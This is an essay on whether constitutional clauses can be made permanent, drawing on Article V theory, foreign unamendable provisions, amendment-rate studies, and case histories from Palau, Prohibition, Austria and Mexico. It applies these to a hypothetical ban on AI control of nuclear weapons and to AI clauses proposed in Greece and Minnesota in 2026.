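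The political scientist William Harris proposed a less drastic route in *The Interpretable Constitution* (1993), which Bryant discusses. Harris agrees that Article V cannot be used to shut off Article V. But he thinks the country could add an unamendable clause through Article VII, which provided for state conventions to ratify the original Constitution. The founding generation treated that process as enough to replace its fundamental law, so Harris thinks it carries the full authority of the people. Bryant replies that the founders' authority did not come from the process.

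Harris's route also has a practical difficulty. Article VII required nine of the thirteen states to ratify. The same proportion today would be 35 of 50, three fewer than an ordinary amendment needs. In 1788 the new Constitution took effect only among the states that had ratified it, so it is not clear why the other 15 states would now have to accept a permanent clause they had rejected.

### Can an amending rule change itself?

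The Corwin Amendment would have removed a subject from the reach of Article V without changing the article's words. This raises the question of whether an amendment rule can be used to change itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that it cannot. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, accepts much of Ross's logic but rejects his legal conclusion.

Suppose, to simplify, that the only way to amend a constitution is for three-fourths of the states to ratify the change. The states use this rule to adopt a different one, under which amendments need a majority in a national referendum and the states have no say. Ross treats the change as a deduction:

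1. An amendment is valid if, and only if, three-fourths of the states ratify it.
2. Three-fourths of the states have ratified the new rule.
3. Therefore the new rule is valid, and an amendment is valid if, and only if, a majority of voters approve it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise. This cannot happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises, so Ross concluded that the new rule could not become law in this way. A natural objection is that the two rules are never in force at the same time. Suber explains in *Self-Application* that Ross would answer that the new rule gets its authority only from the old one. The old rule therefore has to be a premise, even if it lapses when the new one takes effect.

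If Ross is right, ratification could not have made the Corwin Amendment law, because the amendment would have replaced the existing amending rule with a narrower one. By the same reasoning, the states could not use Article V to make amendment easier. State practice is strong evidence against Ross's view. Suber counted 47 states that had amended their own amending clauses, and found no court that had struck down such a change for contradicting itself.

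Ross's second objection was that a sentence referring to itself has no meaning. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered with an example very close to what Pugh wanted: "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section." Hart pointed out that this sentence also refers to other things, so a reader can tell what it forbids. Suber thinks Hart is clearly right about this.

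Hart's broader theory also offers a reply to the first objection. Hart held that the most basic rules of a legal system are law because officials and the public accept them as law. So a new amending rule can become valid if they accept it, even if nobody can deduce it from the old one.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart also distinguished two kinds of unlimited lawmaking power. A *continuing* power is complete at every moment, so its holders can never give any of it up. Holders of a *self-embracing* power can permanently limit or abolish it. The Corwin Amendment could not have stopped a later amendment if the power under Article V is continuing, but Douglas may have been right if it is self-embracing.

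Hart treats the choice between the two as a question of fact that depends on what courts and officials accept. There is little evidence of what they accept about Article V. The country has never formally amended it, and Suber, in *Omnipotence and Immutability*, reports no American ruling that an amending power cannot bind its successors. Suber still expects attempts at permanence to fail, because he thinks law can tolerate a contradiction but not a rule that nobody may ever change. His prediction is partly about how judges and officials behave, and there are few cases to test it on.

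In one of those cases, a section of New Mexico's 1911 constitution provides that another section, on how to propose and ratify amendments, can be changed only through a convention. In 1970 the state's attorney general, James Maloney, advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal the protecting section, which is the first step in a two-step repeal. Suber, in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, calls this the closest thing in American law to official approval of such a move. But the opinion was only advisory, and other opinions from the same office contradict it. Attempts to repeal the protecting section in 1965, 1970 and 1971 all failed.

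### Three versions of the test clause

The theories give different answers for different wordings. Suppose the Constitution contains one of these:

- **Version 1:** "No amendment shall authorize Congress to let an AI system decide on nuclear use."
- **Version 2:** the same sentence, followed by "This article may not be amended."
- **Version 3:** "Without the consent of every state, no amendment shall authorize Congress to let an AI system decide on nuclear use."

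Years later, two-thirds of each house of Congress and 38 states want to give Congress the forbidden power. The table shows what they would have to do.

| Theory | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading, if Article V can limit itself for good | Two amendments, 38 states each | No lawful way | Two amendments, 38 states each |
| Literal reading, if it cannot | Two amendments, 38 states each | Two amendments, 38 states each | Two amendments, 38 states each |
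| Implied ban on repeal | No lawful way | No lawful way | All 50 states |
| Equal powers (Mason, Wade, Bryant) | One amendment, 38 states | One amendment, 38 states | One amendment, 38 states |
| Ross | One amendment; the clause never became law | One amendment; the clause never became law | One amendment; the clause never became law |

On a literal reading, a clause protects only what it names. Suber reads clauses this way unless they expressly protect themselves. Version 1 does not mention its own repeal, so it is open to two-step repeal. The same method defeats version 3, because the states can repeal the unanimity requirement before it applies. Version 2 protects itself, so the result depends on whether Article V is a self-embracing power, which can limit itself permanently, or a continuing one, which cannot.

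The third row shows what happens if a court reads a ban on repeal into the clause. This reading has good precedent. Suber notes in *Paradox of Self-Amendment* that most commentators read such a ban into the equal-suffrage clause, since the protection would otherwise be pointless. Douglas's reading of the Corwin clause does not quite fit this row, because he thought the states could override the clause if they were unanimous.

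Bryant does not discuss a version that requires every state's consent. But the argument from equal powers seems to apply to it, because one group of 38 states would be requiring a later group of 38 to get the consent of the other 12.

Drafters could strengthen version 3 by adding that its own repeal also needs every state's consent. Hart thought that a legislature with continuing power could require its successors to follow a harder procedure, as long as it left them some way to act. If that holds for amendments, a self-protecting version 3 would bind even where version 2 failed. But a single state could then keep the limit in place after the other 49 had good reason to drop it.

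Congress could propose two amendments on the same day, one repealing the test clause and one granting the power, or it could write a single amendment that does the first in one section and the second in the next. The choice should matter little, because both methods would violate the Corwin Amendment's purpose if it was binding, and both would work if it was not. Linder thinks that "only a hidebound formalist" would care which method Congress used. A strict court might still insist that the repeal take effect first, so careful opponents would use two amendments and ratify the repeal first.

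### Who would enforce the ban

Suppose version 2 is in force and 38 states ratify the forbidden amendment anyway. The ban then has no effect unless someone with authority declares the new amendment void, and there is little reason in American history to expect that.

According to Justia's *Amendment of the Constitution*, opponents of the Thirteenth Amendment argued in Congress in 1864 that the amending process could not make so large a change in the internal affairs of the states. In effect, they claimed that the Constitution already contained an unwritten rule like the Corwin clause. The House approved the amendment anyway in January 1865. A ratified Corwin Amendment would have given the opponents a much stronger case, but the same Congress would have decided whether to accept it.

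The Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments. In the *National Prohibition Cases* (1920), lawyers attacking the Eighteenth Amendment argued that amendments may only correct errors in the original Constitution and may not contain ordinary legislation or take over the states' sovereign powers. In *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), opponents of women's suffrage relied on the equal-suffrage clause. They argued that a state that had not ratified the Nineteenth Amendment would lose its equal vote in the Senate, because people the state had not authorized to vote would be choosing its senators. The Court upheld both amendments and said little about these objections.

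Neither case decides what would happen to an unamendable clause. The challengers asked the Court to find limits that the text does not state, and Bryant points out that both amendments remained open to repeal. A state court once enforced a written limit. The Arkansas constitution of 1836 declared its bill of rights "forever" beyond the general powers of government. An 1846 amendment let justices of the peace try assault cases without the indictment that the bill of rights required. In *Eason v. State* (1851), the Arkansas Supreme Court refused to give the amendment effect and held that only a convention could change those rights. The decision supports judicial enforcement, and courts in some other countries also strike down amendments. But the Arkansas limit came from the original constitution, so the case does not show that a limit added by amendment would bind.

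Federal courts might decline to rule. In *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide whether Kansas's ratification of a proposed child labor amendment counted after the state had first rejected it. Many scholars have criticized the decision, and a court could distinguish a dispute about an amendment's content because *Coleman* dealt with procedure. If *Coleman* applied, Congress would judge whether the new amendment violated the test clause, after two-thirds of each house had just voted to propose it.

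Pozen and Schmidt (2021), in *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V*, defend a version of *Coleman*, partly because Congress can settle an amendment's status faster and more democratically than the Court can. They also argue that amendments succeed mainly because people accept them, not because they satisfy every rule. In 1921, the Supreme Court called it "quite untenable" to think the states could still revive what is now the Twenty-Seventh Amendment. The states later finished ratifying it, and the country now treats it as part of the Constitution.

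The political scientist Mark Brandon, whose 1995 essay on the Corwin Amendment Bryant discusses, doubts that a court could successfully hold any amendment unconstitutional, because an established institution would find it very hard to defy a public strong enough to pass one. On this view, a court would have struggled to strike down either the Corwin Amendment or a later amendment abolishing slavery, and Brandon concedes that the Corwin Amendment could not have stopped such a later amendment. Bryant replies that this leaves the Corwin Amendment valid but without legal effect. The criticism seems right, since the clause was meant only to restrict later amendments.

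A lawsuit to enforce the test clause would also be hard to start. Prohibition closed breweries, whose owners had an obvious reason to sue. An amendment letting Congress give an AI system control over nuclear weapons would not harm any particular person in a way a court could easily recognize, at least until Congress used the power. Even then, the details would probably be secret, and there might be no clear injury until a nuclear strike.

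## What became of clauses meant to be permanent

Courts outside the United States have often had to decide whether an unamendable clause binds later amenders, because such clauses have become common. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) found an unamendable provision in 17 percent of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27 percent of those adopted between 1945 and 1988, and 53 percent of those adopted between 1989 and 2013. Part of the recent growth came from formerly communist countries, whose drafters wanted to rule out a return to dictatorship.

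Most of these clauses protect things like democracy, republican government and basic rights, which few later majorities openly oppose. A limit on one technology is a more ordinary policy. Several countries have put such limits in their constitutions, but have usually left them open to amendment.

### How courts enforce or dissolve permanent clauses

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, adopted in 1949, forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in lawmaking, or the principles in two other articles, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters had in mind the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Thomas Dehler, who became the first justice minister, thought the clause would at least deny another dictatorship the "mask of legality", though he did not expect it to prevent one.

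The Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under this clause. It came closest in 1970, when it upheld a 1968 amendment by five votes to three. The amendment let the authorities tap telephones without telling the people affected, and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appoints. The majority read Article 79(3) as a ban on abandoning the protected principles, which left parliament room to modify them for good reasons. In 2004 the court upheld another amendment, on bugging private homes, but struck down much of the statute implementing it. The clause has therefore influenced German law mainly through interpretation. No two-thirds majority has tried to abolish German democracy, so nobody knows how well the clause would work against the threat it was mainly written to stop.

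India's basic structure doctrine comes from *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), in which the head of a Hindu monastery challenged land reforms and the amendments that supported them. The judges ruled, seven to six, that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its basic structure. A day later the government passed over the three most senior judges, who had all ruled against it, and appointed a more junior one as chief justice.

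Parliament then tried to remove the limit with a 1976 amendment, which declared that its amending power had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. In *Minerva Mills* (1980) the Supreme Court struck this down too, because a limited amending power was itself part of the basic structure. This blocked the first step of a two-step repeal. The court still uses the doctrine, and in 2015 relied on it to strike down an amendment that would have given politicians a larger role in appointing judges. Critics can fairly object that the judges decide what belongs to the basic structure and have used the doctrine to protect their own power.

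Roznai would justify such rulings with a theory close to Bryant's distinction between constituent power and the amending power. The makers of a constitution delegate the power to amend it, and a delegate cannot use that power to destroy the constitution it came from. The makers can also limit the delegate expressly, as the makers of Germany's constitution did. Like Bryant's account, this theory does little to support the test clause, because the clause would itself be an amendment. It would also be hard to argue that a rule about AI and nuclear weapons is one of the foundations of the US Constitution.

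The Honduran constitution of 1982 had one of the strictest protections against amendment. It barred anyone who had served as president from serving again, and officials who proposed changing this rule would lose their posts at once. Article 374 made the ban unamendable and forbade any amendment of itself, so it was self-entrenched, like version 2 of the test clause.

In April 2015 the constitutional chamber of the Honduran Supreme Court set aside the ban on presidential re-election without any constitutional amendment. A former president and a group of legislators, mostly from the party of President Juan Orlando Hernández, had asked it to. In 2012, when Hernández was president of Congress, the legislature had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges and chosen their replacements. The chamber ruled that the ban violated rights to free expression and political participation, including rights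 under the American Convention on Human Rights. Hernández ran again in 2017 and won a disputed election. In 2021, when he was near the end of his second term, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected the idea behind the ruling, advising that presidents have no right to indefinite re-election.

Mexico's 1917 constitution also limits presidents to one term, but it allows amendments to that limit. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) attributes the limit's survival largely to the constitution's legitimacy. Congress loosened the rule in the late 1920s for Álvaro Obregón, but an assassin killed him before he could begin a second term, and Congress restored the full ban in 1933. Mexico's limit has outlasted the Honduran one, which could not be amended. Political support for a rule, and the independence of the judges who interpret it, can matter more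 than its formal protection.

Politicians can also remove a permanent clause openly. Roznai (2014) notes that most unamendable provisions are not themselves shielded from amendment, and that in practice countries can amend them. Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a left-wing revolution, listed 15 matters that no amendment could touch, including collective ownership of the main means of production. The country joined the European Communities in 1986, and its leaders found this item an obstacle. In 1989 they used an ordinary amendment to replace it with the coexistence of public, private and cooperative sectors, but kept the protection of republican government. An AI limit would resemble the economic items on that list more than the republican one, because its value depends on circumstances that may change within a decade or two.

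### Evidence on whether the protection changes outcomes

*Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, by the political scientist Michael Hein, examines 114 decisions by European supreme and constitutional courts between 1945 and 2016 on unamendable and specially protected provisions. "Militant democracy" means restricting people who would use democratic procedures to end democracy. The courts struck down amendments in 28 of the 114 cases, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe and Turkey after 1990. Hein judged that only about a third of those 28 rulings protected democracy, rights or the rule of law from a real encroachment, and that most of the others wrongly restricted democratic self-government.

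In 2009 the main Czech parties agreed to hold an early election and passed a one-time constitutional act to shorten parliament's term, as they had done in 1998. The Constitutional Court struck the act down, relying on a clause that forbids changes to the essentials of a democratic state. People still disagree about whether the court defended the constitution or overruled a reasonable compromise.

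Hein's *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments* extends the analysis to 153 decisions and finds that courts usually showed restraint. The level of democracy, the politicization of judicial appointments and the fragmentation of the party system best explained the exceptions. Hein also says that entrenchment clauses encourage judicial activism, because they give people grounds to challenge amendments and judges grounds to hear those challenges.

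These studies count lawsuits, so they miss cases where a clause discourages politicians from proposing an amendment, which may be the main way such clauses work. The line between justified and illegitimate rulings also depends on Hein's judgment. Still, the numbers are a reason to doubt that a court would enforce an AI limit only in the cases its drafters had in mind.

Researchers have also tested whether countries with stricter amendment procedures amend their constitutions less. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton found no reliable effect of the rules in data on 790 past and present constitutions, and they put more weight on amendment culture. They measured that culture by the amendment rate under a country's previous constitution. Blake, Cozza and colleagues (2023) object to this measure in *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional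 Amendment Rates* because countries often keep the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution, so the earlier rate could partly reflect the rule.

Tsebelis, in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* (2025), reaches the opposite conclusion from Ginsburg and Melton using only the 103 democracies in his index. The outcome he measures is the share of democratic years in which a country amended its constitution. His main equation is:

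amendment rate = 0.519 − 0.298 × rigidity

The model predicts amendments in about 25 percent of years for a country with the average rigidity score of 0.89, and in about 8 percent for one with the American score of 1.489. Tsebelis also asked country experts to identify fundamental amendments, which transformed at least one area of the constitution. The predicted rate for these is about 4 percent of years at the average score and less than half a percent at the American score.

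Countries with rigid constitutions also differ less from one another in how often they amend them than countries with flexible ones do. Tsebelis expected this, since an easy rule permits amendments but does not require them. One weakness is that he counts an amendment as fundamental if a court later strikes it down on its substance, which mixes successful changes with failed ones. The comparison also cannot fully separate the effect of strict rules from the effects of other features of the countries that chose them.

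Blake and colleagues found a similar effect of rigidity, but also found more amendments in countries with greater civic activism and political trust. They note that India and Spain have similarly flexible rules, yet India's amendment rate is more than ten times Spain's. Together, the studies moderately support the view that high thresholds make amendments rarer. They do not measure how long an individual protected rule lasts, which supporters of an AI limit would most want to know.

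### How long constitutions last

A constitutional limit can also disappear when a country replaces the whole constitution. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that only half of constitutions live more than 19 years. Assuming that the risk of replacement is the same every year and in every country, the chance that a constitution survives for *t* years is:

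S(t) = (1/2)^(t/19)

This implies a yearly risk of about 3.6 percent. The chance of survival is 69 percent after 10 years, 16 percent after 50 and less than 3 percent after 100.

The constant-risk assumption is only roughly right. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, an earlier paper by the same group, estimated that 19 percent of constitutions reach age 50, a little more than the formula predicts. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes the book's finding that the yearly risk peaks at 27 per 1,000 around age 15 and falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age 50. Those rates are hard to reconcile with the book's median lifespan of 19 years, because about 60 percent of constitutions would survive that long if the risk never rose above 27 per 1,000. The rates are better evidence that the risk declines with age than of its exact level.

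The larger problem is that constitutions last much longer in some countries than in others. In the 2007 paper, the average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Under the formula, a constitution would have about one chance in 5,700 of lasting 237 years, as the American one has. The average risk is therefore a poor guide for the United States, but a better one for a country drafting a new constitution with an AI limit.

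A clause can also outlive its constitution if the next drafters copy it. France first forbade amendments to its republican form of government in 1884. The ban did not stop the Vichy regime from replacing the republic with an authoritarian state in 1940, but the constitutions of 1946 and 1958 both repeated it.

Strict amendment rules may shorten a constitution's life. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70 percent chance of reaching age 50, against 13 percent for one that is hard to amend. ("Easy" and "hard" mean one standard deviation above and below the average ease of amendment.) They reason that leaders who cannot legally change an inconvenient rule have more reason to discard the whole document. In Peru and Venezuela, for example, Alberto Fujimori and Hugo Chávez faced legislative opposition to ordinary amendments, and each oversaw a new constitution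 that extended the president's term.

The estimate is an association across very different countries, so it doesn't prove that making the US Constitution easier to amend would make it last longer. One unamendable clause also doesn't make a whole constitution rigid, since politicians can still change everything else. The risk would grow if the clause blocked something a government considered essential, which could well happen with military AI.

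### Palau's nuclear clause

Among constitutional bans on a technology, Palau's came under the most direct outside pressure. The United States administered the Pacific island country under a United Nations trusteeship when it wrote its constitution, and it had about 15,000 people. Voters approved the constitution in 1979 with 92 percent in favor. After a political dispute and a failed revision, they approved it again in 1980, and it took effect in 1981.

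The text reproduced by PacLII, an online library of Pacific law, required three-fourths of the votes in a national referendum for any agreement authorizing the "use, testing, storage or disposal" of nuclear, chemical, gas or biological weapons. A second provision required the same majority before anyone could use, test, store or dispose of such weapons, nuclear power plants or their waste in Palau.

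The United States offered Palau a Compact of Free Association, which would give it self-government and substantial aid in return for American military rights. The American armed forces would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, so the Compact conflicted with Palau's constitution, and Palau voted on the Compact eight times.

| Date | Question | Approximate yes vote | Outcome |
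|---|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | Compact | 62% | Below three-fourths |
| September 1984 | Compact | 67% | Below three-fourths |
| February 1986 | Compact | 72% | Court required three-fourths |
| December 1986 | Compact | 66% | Below three-fourths |
| June 1987 | Compact | 68% | Below three-fourths |
| August 1987 | Amendment to exempt the Compact | Over 70% | Court struck it down in 1988 |
| August 1987 | Compact | 73% | Failed along with the amendment |
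| February 1990 | Compact | 61% | Below three-fourths |
| November 1992 | Amendment to lower the threshold for the Compact | 62% | Passed |
| November 1993 | Compact | 68% | Approved by simple majority |

Before the February 1986 vote, negotiators had added an American promise not to use, test, store or dispose of nuclear weapons in Palau. President Lazarus Salii argued that a simple majority was now enough. Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organization, puts the yes vote at 72.5 percent on a turnout of 71 percent. Yutaka Gibbons, a high chief, and other opponents sued. According to a letter from the plaintiffs' lawyer that the United Nations (1986) circulated, Palau's highest court held in *Gibbons v. Salii* on September 17, 1986, that three sections of the Compact still conflicted with the nuclear provisions. One of those sections gave the United States the right to operate nuclear-capable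 ships and aircraft in Palau.

In 1987 the government ran short of money and laid off most of its workers. Some of them threatened opponents of the Compact, and gunmen killed the father of one prominent opponent. The plaintiffs challenging that August's amendment dropped their case, then refiled it the next year. In *Fritz v. Salii* (1988) the courts held the amendment invalid because of how the legislature had proposed it.

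The 1992 amendment succeeded because amending the constitution was easier than overriding its nuclear clause. An amendment needed only a majority of the national vote and a majority in three-fourths of Palau's 16 states. Supporters of the Compact used the amendment to lower the threshold for approving it. Voters then approved the Compact in 1993 with 68 percent, a smaller share than in two of the earlier, failed votes, and it took effect in October 1994. The nuclear rule remains in the constitution's text, as reproduced in Constitute's *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)*, because the amendment made an exception only for the Compact.

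*Palau* (1994), an article in the antinuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, blames American pressure for the repeated referendums. That pressure was real, but most Palauan voters also supported the Compact in all eight votes. The three-fourths rule delayed the Compact for more than ten years, and it is hard to see what else could have done so. By the time the rule no longer blocked it, the Cold War had ended and the United States had announced that it was removing tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships. The delay may therefore have achieved much of what the clause's supporters wanted.

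### Prohibition in the United States

The American Prospect's *Constitutional Amendmentitis* (1995) counts Prohibition and its repeal as the only two US amendments that tried outright to govern social policy. This count makes the record of policy bans look poor because it leaves out the Thirteenth Amendment, whose ban on slavery applies to private slaveholders as well as governments and is still in force. Prohibition's failure does not prove that a constitutional ban on a private activity must fail.

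Temperance groups spent decades preparing for the Eighteenth Amendment. According to Blake and colleagues, the groups started by enforcing local nuisance laws, moved on to state constitutions, won a federal law against shipping alcohol between states, and only then sought a national amendment. When the states ratified it in 1919, many already had their own bans. The amendment forbade making, selling and transporting "intoxicating liquors", but not drinking them.

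The Eighteenth Amendment gave Congress and the states concurrent power to enforce Prohibition, without requiring either to use it. Maryland never passed an enforcement law, and New York repealed its own in 1923. Smuggling, illegal bars and organized crime turned many people against Prohibition. The Great Depression added a financial argument for repeal, because legal alcohol would bring in taxes and jobs. The Anti-Saloon League and other temperance groups defended the amendment, but they lost much of their influence over Congress in the 1932 election. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and the states completed ratification that December.

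Congress had begun to weaken Prohibition before the Eighteenth Amendment was repealed. The amendment did not define "intoxicating", and Congress had originally set the limit at 0.5 percent alcohol. In March 1933 it legalized beer of up to 3.2 percent, so people in many states could buy legal beer eight months before repeal. An ordinary majority could therefore change much of what the amendment meant without meeting Article V's thresholds for changing its text.

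### Austria's ban on nuclear power

Austria's ban on nuclear power began with a referendum in November 1978. Voters rejected the start-up of a finished power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, by 50.5 percent to 49.5, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Parliament then passed an ordinary law against generating electricity from nuclear fission. Industry and some politicians hoped to reverse the decision, but an attempt to reopen it failed in parliament in 1985. The Chernobyl disaster the following year ended most of the remaining support for nuclear power.

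In 1999 Austria's parliament raised the country's ban on nuclear power to constitutional rank, with no party opposed. The new constitutional law forbids building or operating nuclear power stations in Austria, and making, storing, transporting, testing or using nuclear weapons there. The main chamber of parliament could repeal it with a two-thirds vote, a much lower barrier than the one for amending the US Constitution.

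The ban has held, but the constitutional law has hardly been tested. It came 21 years after the original ban, when almost all politicians already supported the ban, and no large party has seriously pursued repeal since. Austria can also import electricity from neighbors with nuclear plants, which makes the ban easier to keep. Austria has had less success stopping nuclear power elsewhere, and in 2020 the European Court of Justice rejected its challenge to British subsidies for the Hinkley Point C plant. The ordinary law of 1978 is probably better evidence of durability, since it survived its most difficult years without constitutional protection.

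### Mexico's amendment on maize

Mexico amended its constitution in March 2025 to require that maize grown in the country be free of certain genetic modifications. The lower house approved the change by 409 votes to 69 and the Senate by 97 to 16, and a majority of state legislatures then ratified it. President Claudia Sheinbaum proposed the amendment, with support from farmers' and environmental groups that had long campaigned to protect native maize.

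The pressure came mainly from trade. Mexico buys large quantities of American maize for animal feed, most of it genetically modified. In December 2024 a panel under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada ruled against earlier Mexican restrictions on using such maize, including a ban on it in tortillas, and Mexico dropped them in February 2025. The amendment therefore bans cultivation but not imports, which must undergo a legal assessment of their risks. Like the Corwin Amendment, it mostly preserved the existing position, because court orders had blocked commercial planting of genetically modified maize since 2013.

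The maize ban covers techniques that overcome "the natural barriers of reproduction or recombination", such as transferring genes from other species. Some newer gene editing makes small changes that could also arise naturally, and it's unclear whether the wording covers them. Two-thirds of each house and a majority of the states could repeal the amendment, and Mexican parties with large majorities have often changed the constitution. Mexican courts could not block a repeal, because a separate amendment of October 2024 stopped them from reviewing constitutional amendments. The ban is less than two years old, and no government has wanted to lift it in that time.

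### Comparing the four bans

| Ban | Main pressure | Main defenders | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palau, nuclear weapons | American military policy, need for aid | A voting minority, chiefs and other plaintiffs, courts | For about 12 years; then an exception for the Compact |
| United States, alcohol | Evasion, crime, lost taxes | Temperance groups, Congress until 1933 | For 14 years |
| Austria, nuclear power | Energy costs, a completed plant | Voters, then all major parties | Yes, since 1978; in the constitution since 1999 |
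| Mexico, genetically modified maize | Trade with the United States | The governing party, farmers' and environmental groups | So far, but it is too new to judge |

The formal thresholds do not predict these results. Prohibition was the hardest to repeal but was repealed anyway, while Austria's ban on nuclear power was much easier to repeal and survived. The obvious explanation is that Americans came to want alcohol back and Austrians did not come to want nuclear power. Palau is the one case where the effect of a threshold is easy to see, because voters answered nearly the same question repeatedly and a simple majority would have settled it in 1983.

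Four well-known cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often constitutional bans succeed. A full count might include many bans that nobody challenged and others that governments quietly ignored. The cases also cannot show how much of a ban's effect came from its constitutional status and how much from public support, since countries tend to put a ban in the constitution when it is already popular.

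They are an especially weak guide to technologies that improve quickly. Whiskey was much the same product in 1933 as in 1919, and Austria knew fairly well what electricity it was giving up. If a country bans AI from some use today, the systems available ten years later may be far more capable, and a rival that allows the use may gain a military or economic advantage. Palau felt pressure from a much stronger ally, but no rival was gaining an advantage from its ban.

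## Constitutional clauses about AI and the problem of defining what they cover

Earlier constitutional bans were easier to draft because they covered things that are easy to recognize, such as whiskey and nuclear power stations. AI is much harder to define in a sentence. Politicians in Greece, Minnesota and California nevertheless proposed constitutional clauses about it in 2026, and broader clauses on digital life and brain data are already in force in Geneva and Chile. None of the five claims to be permanent, so a later majority could repeal any of them through the usual amendment procedure, though several are worded so loosely that repeal might be unnecessary.

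### Greece: an aim for AI

Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis presented the Greek clause in May 2026. It is part of a revision that covers 33 articles of the constitution (Papadopoulos 2026, *Greek prime minister pushes for constitutional reform*). Under the clause, AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", with its risks reduced and its advantages realized (Associated Press translation, carried by Newsday). Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the revision for the government, called the changes a long-term guardrail.

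The clause states an aim but forbids nothing. A government could argue that using AI to screen benefit claims serves prosperity, a claimant could argue that it harms freedom, and a judge would have no basis in the text for choosing between them. Konstantinos Komaitis, a digital policy researcher at the Atlantic Council, warned in To Vima that a constitutional mention of AI could be "hollow symbolism". Komaitis wanted duties that citizens could enforce, including a way to contest AI-based decisions, independent audits, and human judgment in decisions that alter someone's life, but the government's sentence includes none of these.

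Greek courts can refuse to apply a law they find unconstitutional, so someone harmed by an AI-based decision could at least invoke the clause in a lawsuit. Another proposal in the same package might narrow this route. Greek Reporter's *Greece Sets Out 30 Major Constitutional Reform Proposals* describes a reshaped Supreme Special Court that could review a bill before it took effect, if the president, the prime minister or Parliament asked. A finding that the bill was constitutional would bind all other courts, so a government could have an AI law cleared before anyone affected by it could challenge it.

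Amending the Greek constitution takes two parliaments with an election between them. The first votes twice on whether a provision needs revision, and the second decides on the revision itself. Proto Thema's *Step by step constitutional revision in Greece* (2026) sets out the majorities, in a parliament of 300:

- A provision that gets fewer than 151 votes in either of the first parliament's votes fails.
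- A provision that gets at least 180 both times needs only 151 in the next parliament.
- A provision that gets between 151 and 179 in either vote needs 180 in the next parliament.

The AI clause, now numbered Article 5B, falls into the last group. Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) ("Constitutional Revision") reports that it received 161 votes in the first round and again on September 16, when 95 members voted against it and 37 voted "present", a form of abstention. No other provision reached 180 either, so the next parliament will decide on the whole package. An election is due by mid-2027.

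If every abstainer had voted yes, the clause would have had 198 votes. According to Skai.gr, there is some room for agreement on provisions with many abstentions, since voting "present" means declining to take a position for now. Mareta (2026) gives less reason for optimism in *Greece is revising its constitution*, reporting that every party except the governing New Democracy rejected the revision, and that New Democracy relied on independents, some from the far right, for extra votes. Mareta complains that the government is writing its own political program into the constitution.

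The election can change the outcome of a revision, as it did last time. In February 2019 the first parliament passed proposals from the governing left-wing party, Syriza, according to Keep Talking Greece's *Greek Parliament adopts Constitutional revisions proposed by Gov't* (2019). New Democracy won the election that July and voted Syriza's proposals down in November, according to Proto Thema's *Constitutional revisions approved* (2019). An inconclusive election in 2027 could cause a different problem. Some constitutional scholars think the revision will lapse if the next parliament cannot form a government and dissolves at once, because the constitution assigns the decision to the next parliament "at its first session", but the government disputes this.

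Once adopted, Article 5B would be fairly hard to remove, though it would not join the constitution's short list of unamendable provisions, which includes the right to develop one's personality in Article 5. Repeal would take two parliaments, as adoption does, and Article 110, in the English text at Ellada24, allows no revision until five years after the last one. A clause adopted in 2027 could not be repealed before 2032. But a government that disliked the clause could probably leave it in place and do what it wanted with AI anyway.

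### Minnesota: a right that AI would not have

The Minnesota constitution lets "all persons" freely speak, write and publish their views. In March 2026, a bipartisan group of legislators proposed adding that this right "does not apply to artificial intelligence". Their bill, *SF 4114* (2026), doesn't define the term.

On a narrow reading, the new sentence means that an AI system has no free-speech right of its own. The proposed ballot question supports this reading, since voters would decide whether AI "does not have the right to free speech". Read this way, the sentence would change very little, because the existing right belongs to persons and an AI system presumably isn't one.

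Critics fear a broad reading of the sentence, which would remove protection from anything an AI system produces, including a political leaflet that someone wrote with a chatbot's help. *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, who calls AI "a tool that people use to write, research and communicate ideas". In his view, people keep their rights when they use AI, as they do when they use a printing press or a camera.

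The bill's sponsor, Senator Erin Maye Quade, was aiming more specifically at the argument that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI made that argument in a lawsuit alleging that its chatbot had played an active part in a Florida teenager's death by suicide. A federal court ruled against the argument, and the parties later settled. The narrow reading would not help in such a case, because the company claimed the protection, not the chatbot. The broad reading would help, but it would also cover the leaflet. Neither reading could affect a defense under the First Amendment, which a state constitution cannot override.

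If a company invoked Minnesota's free-speech guarantee to challenge a state law on chatbots or defend against a family's lawsuit, the other side could cite the clause's exclusion. The clause would not give anyone a new right to sue.

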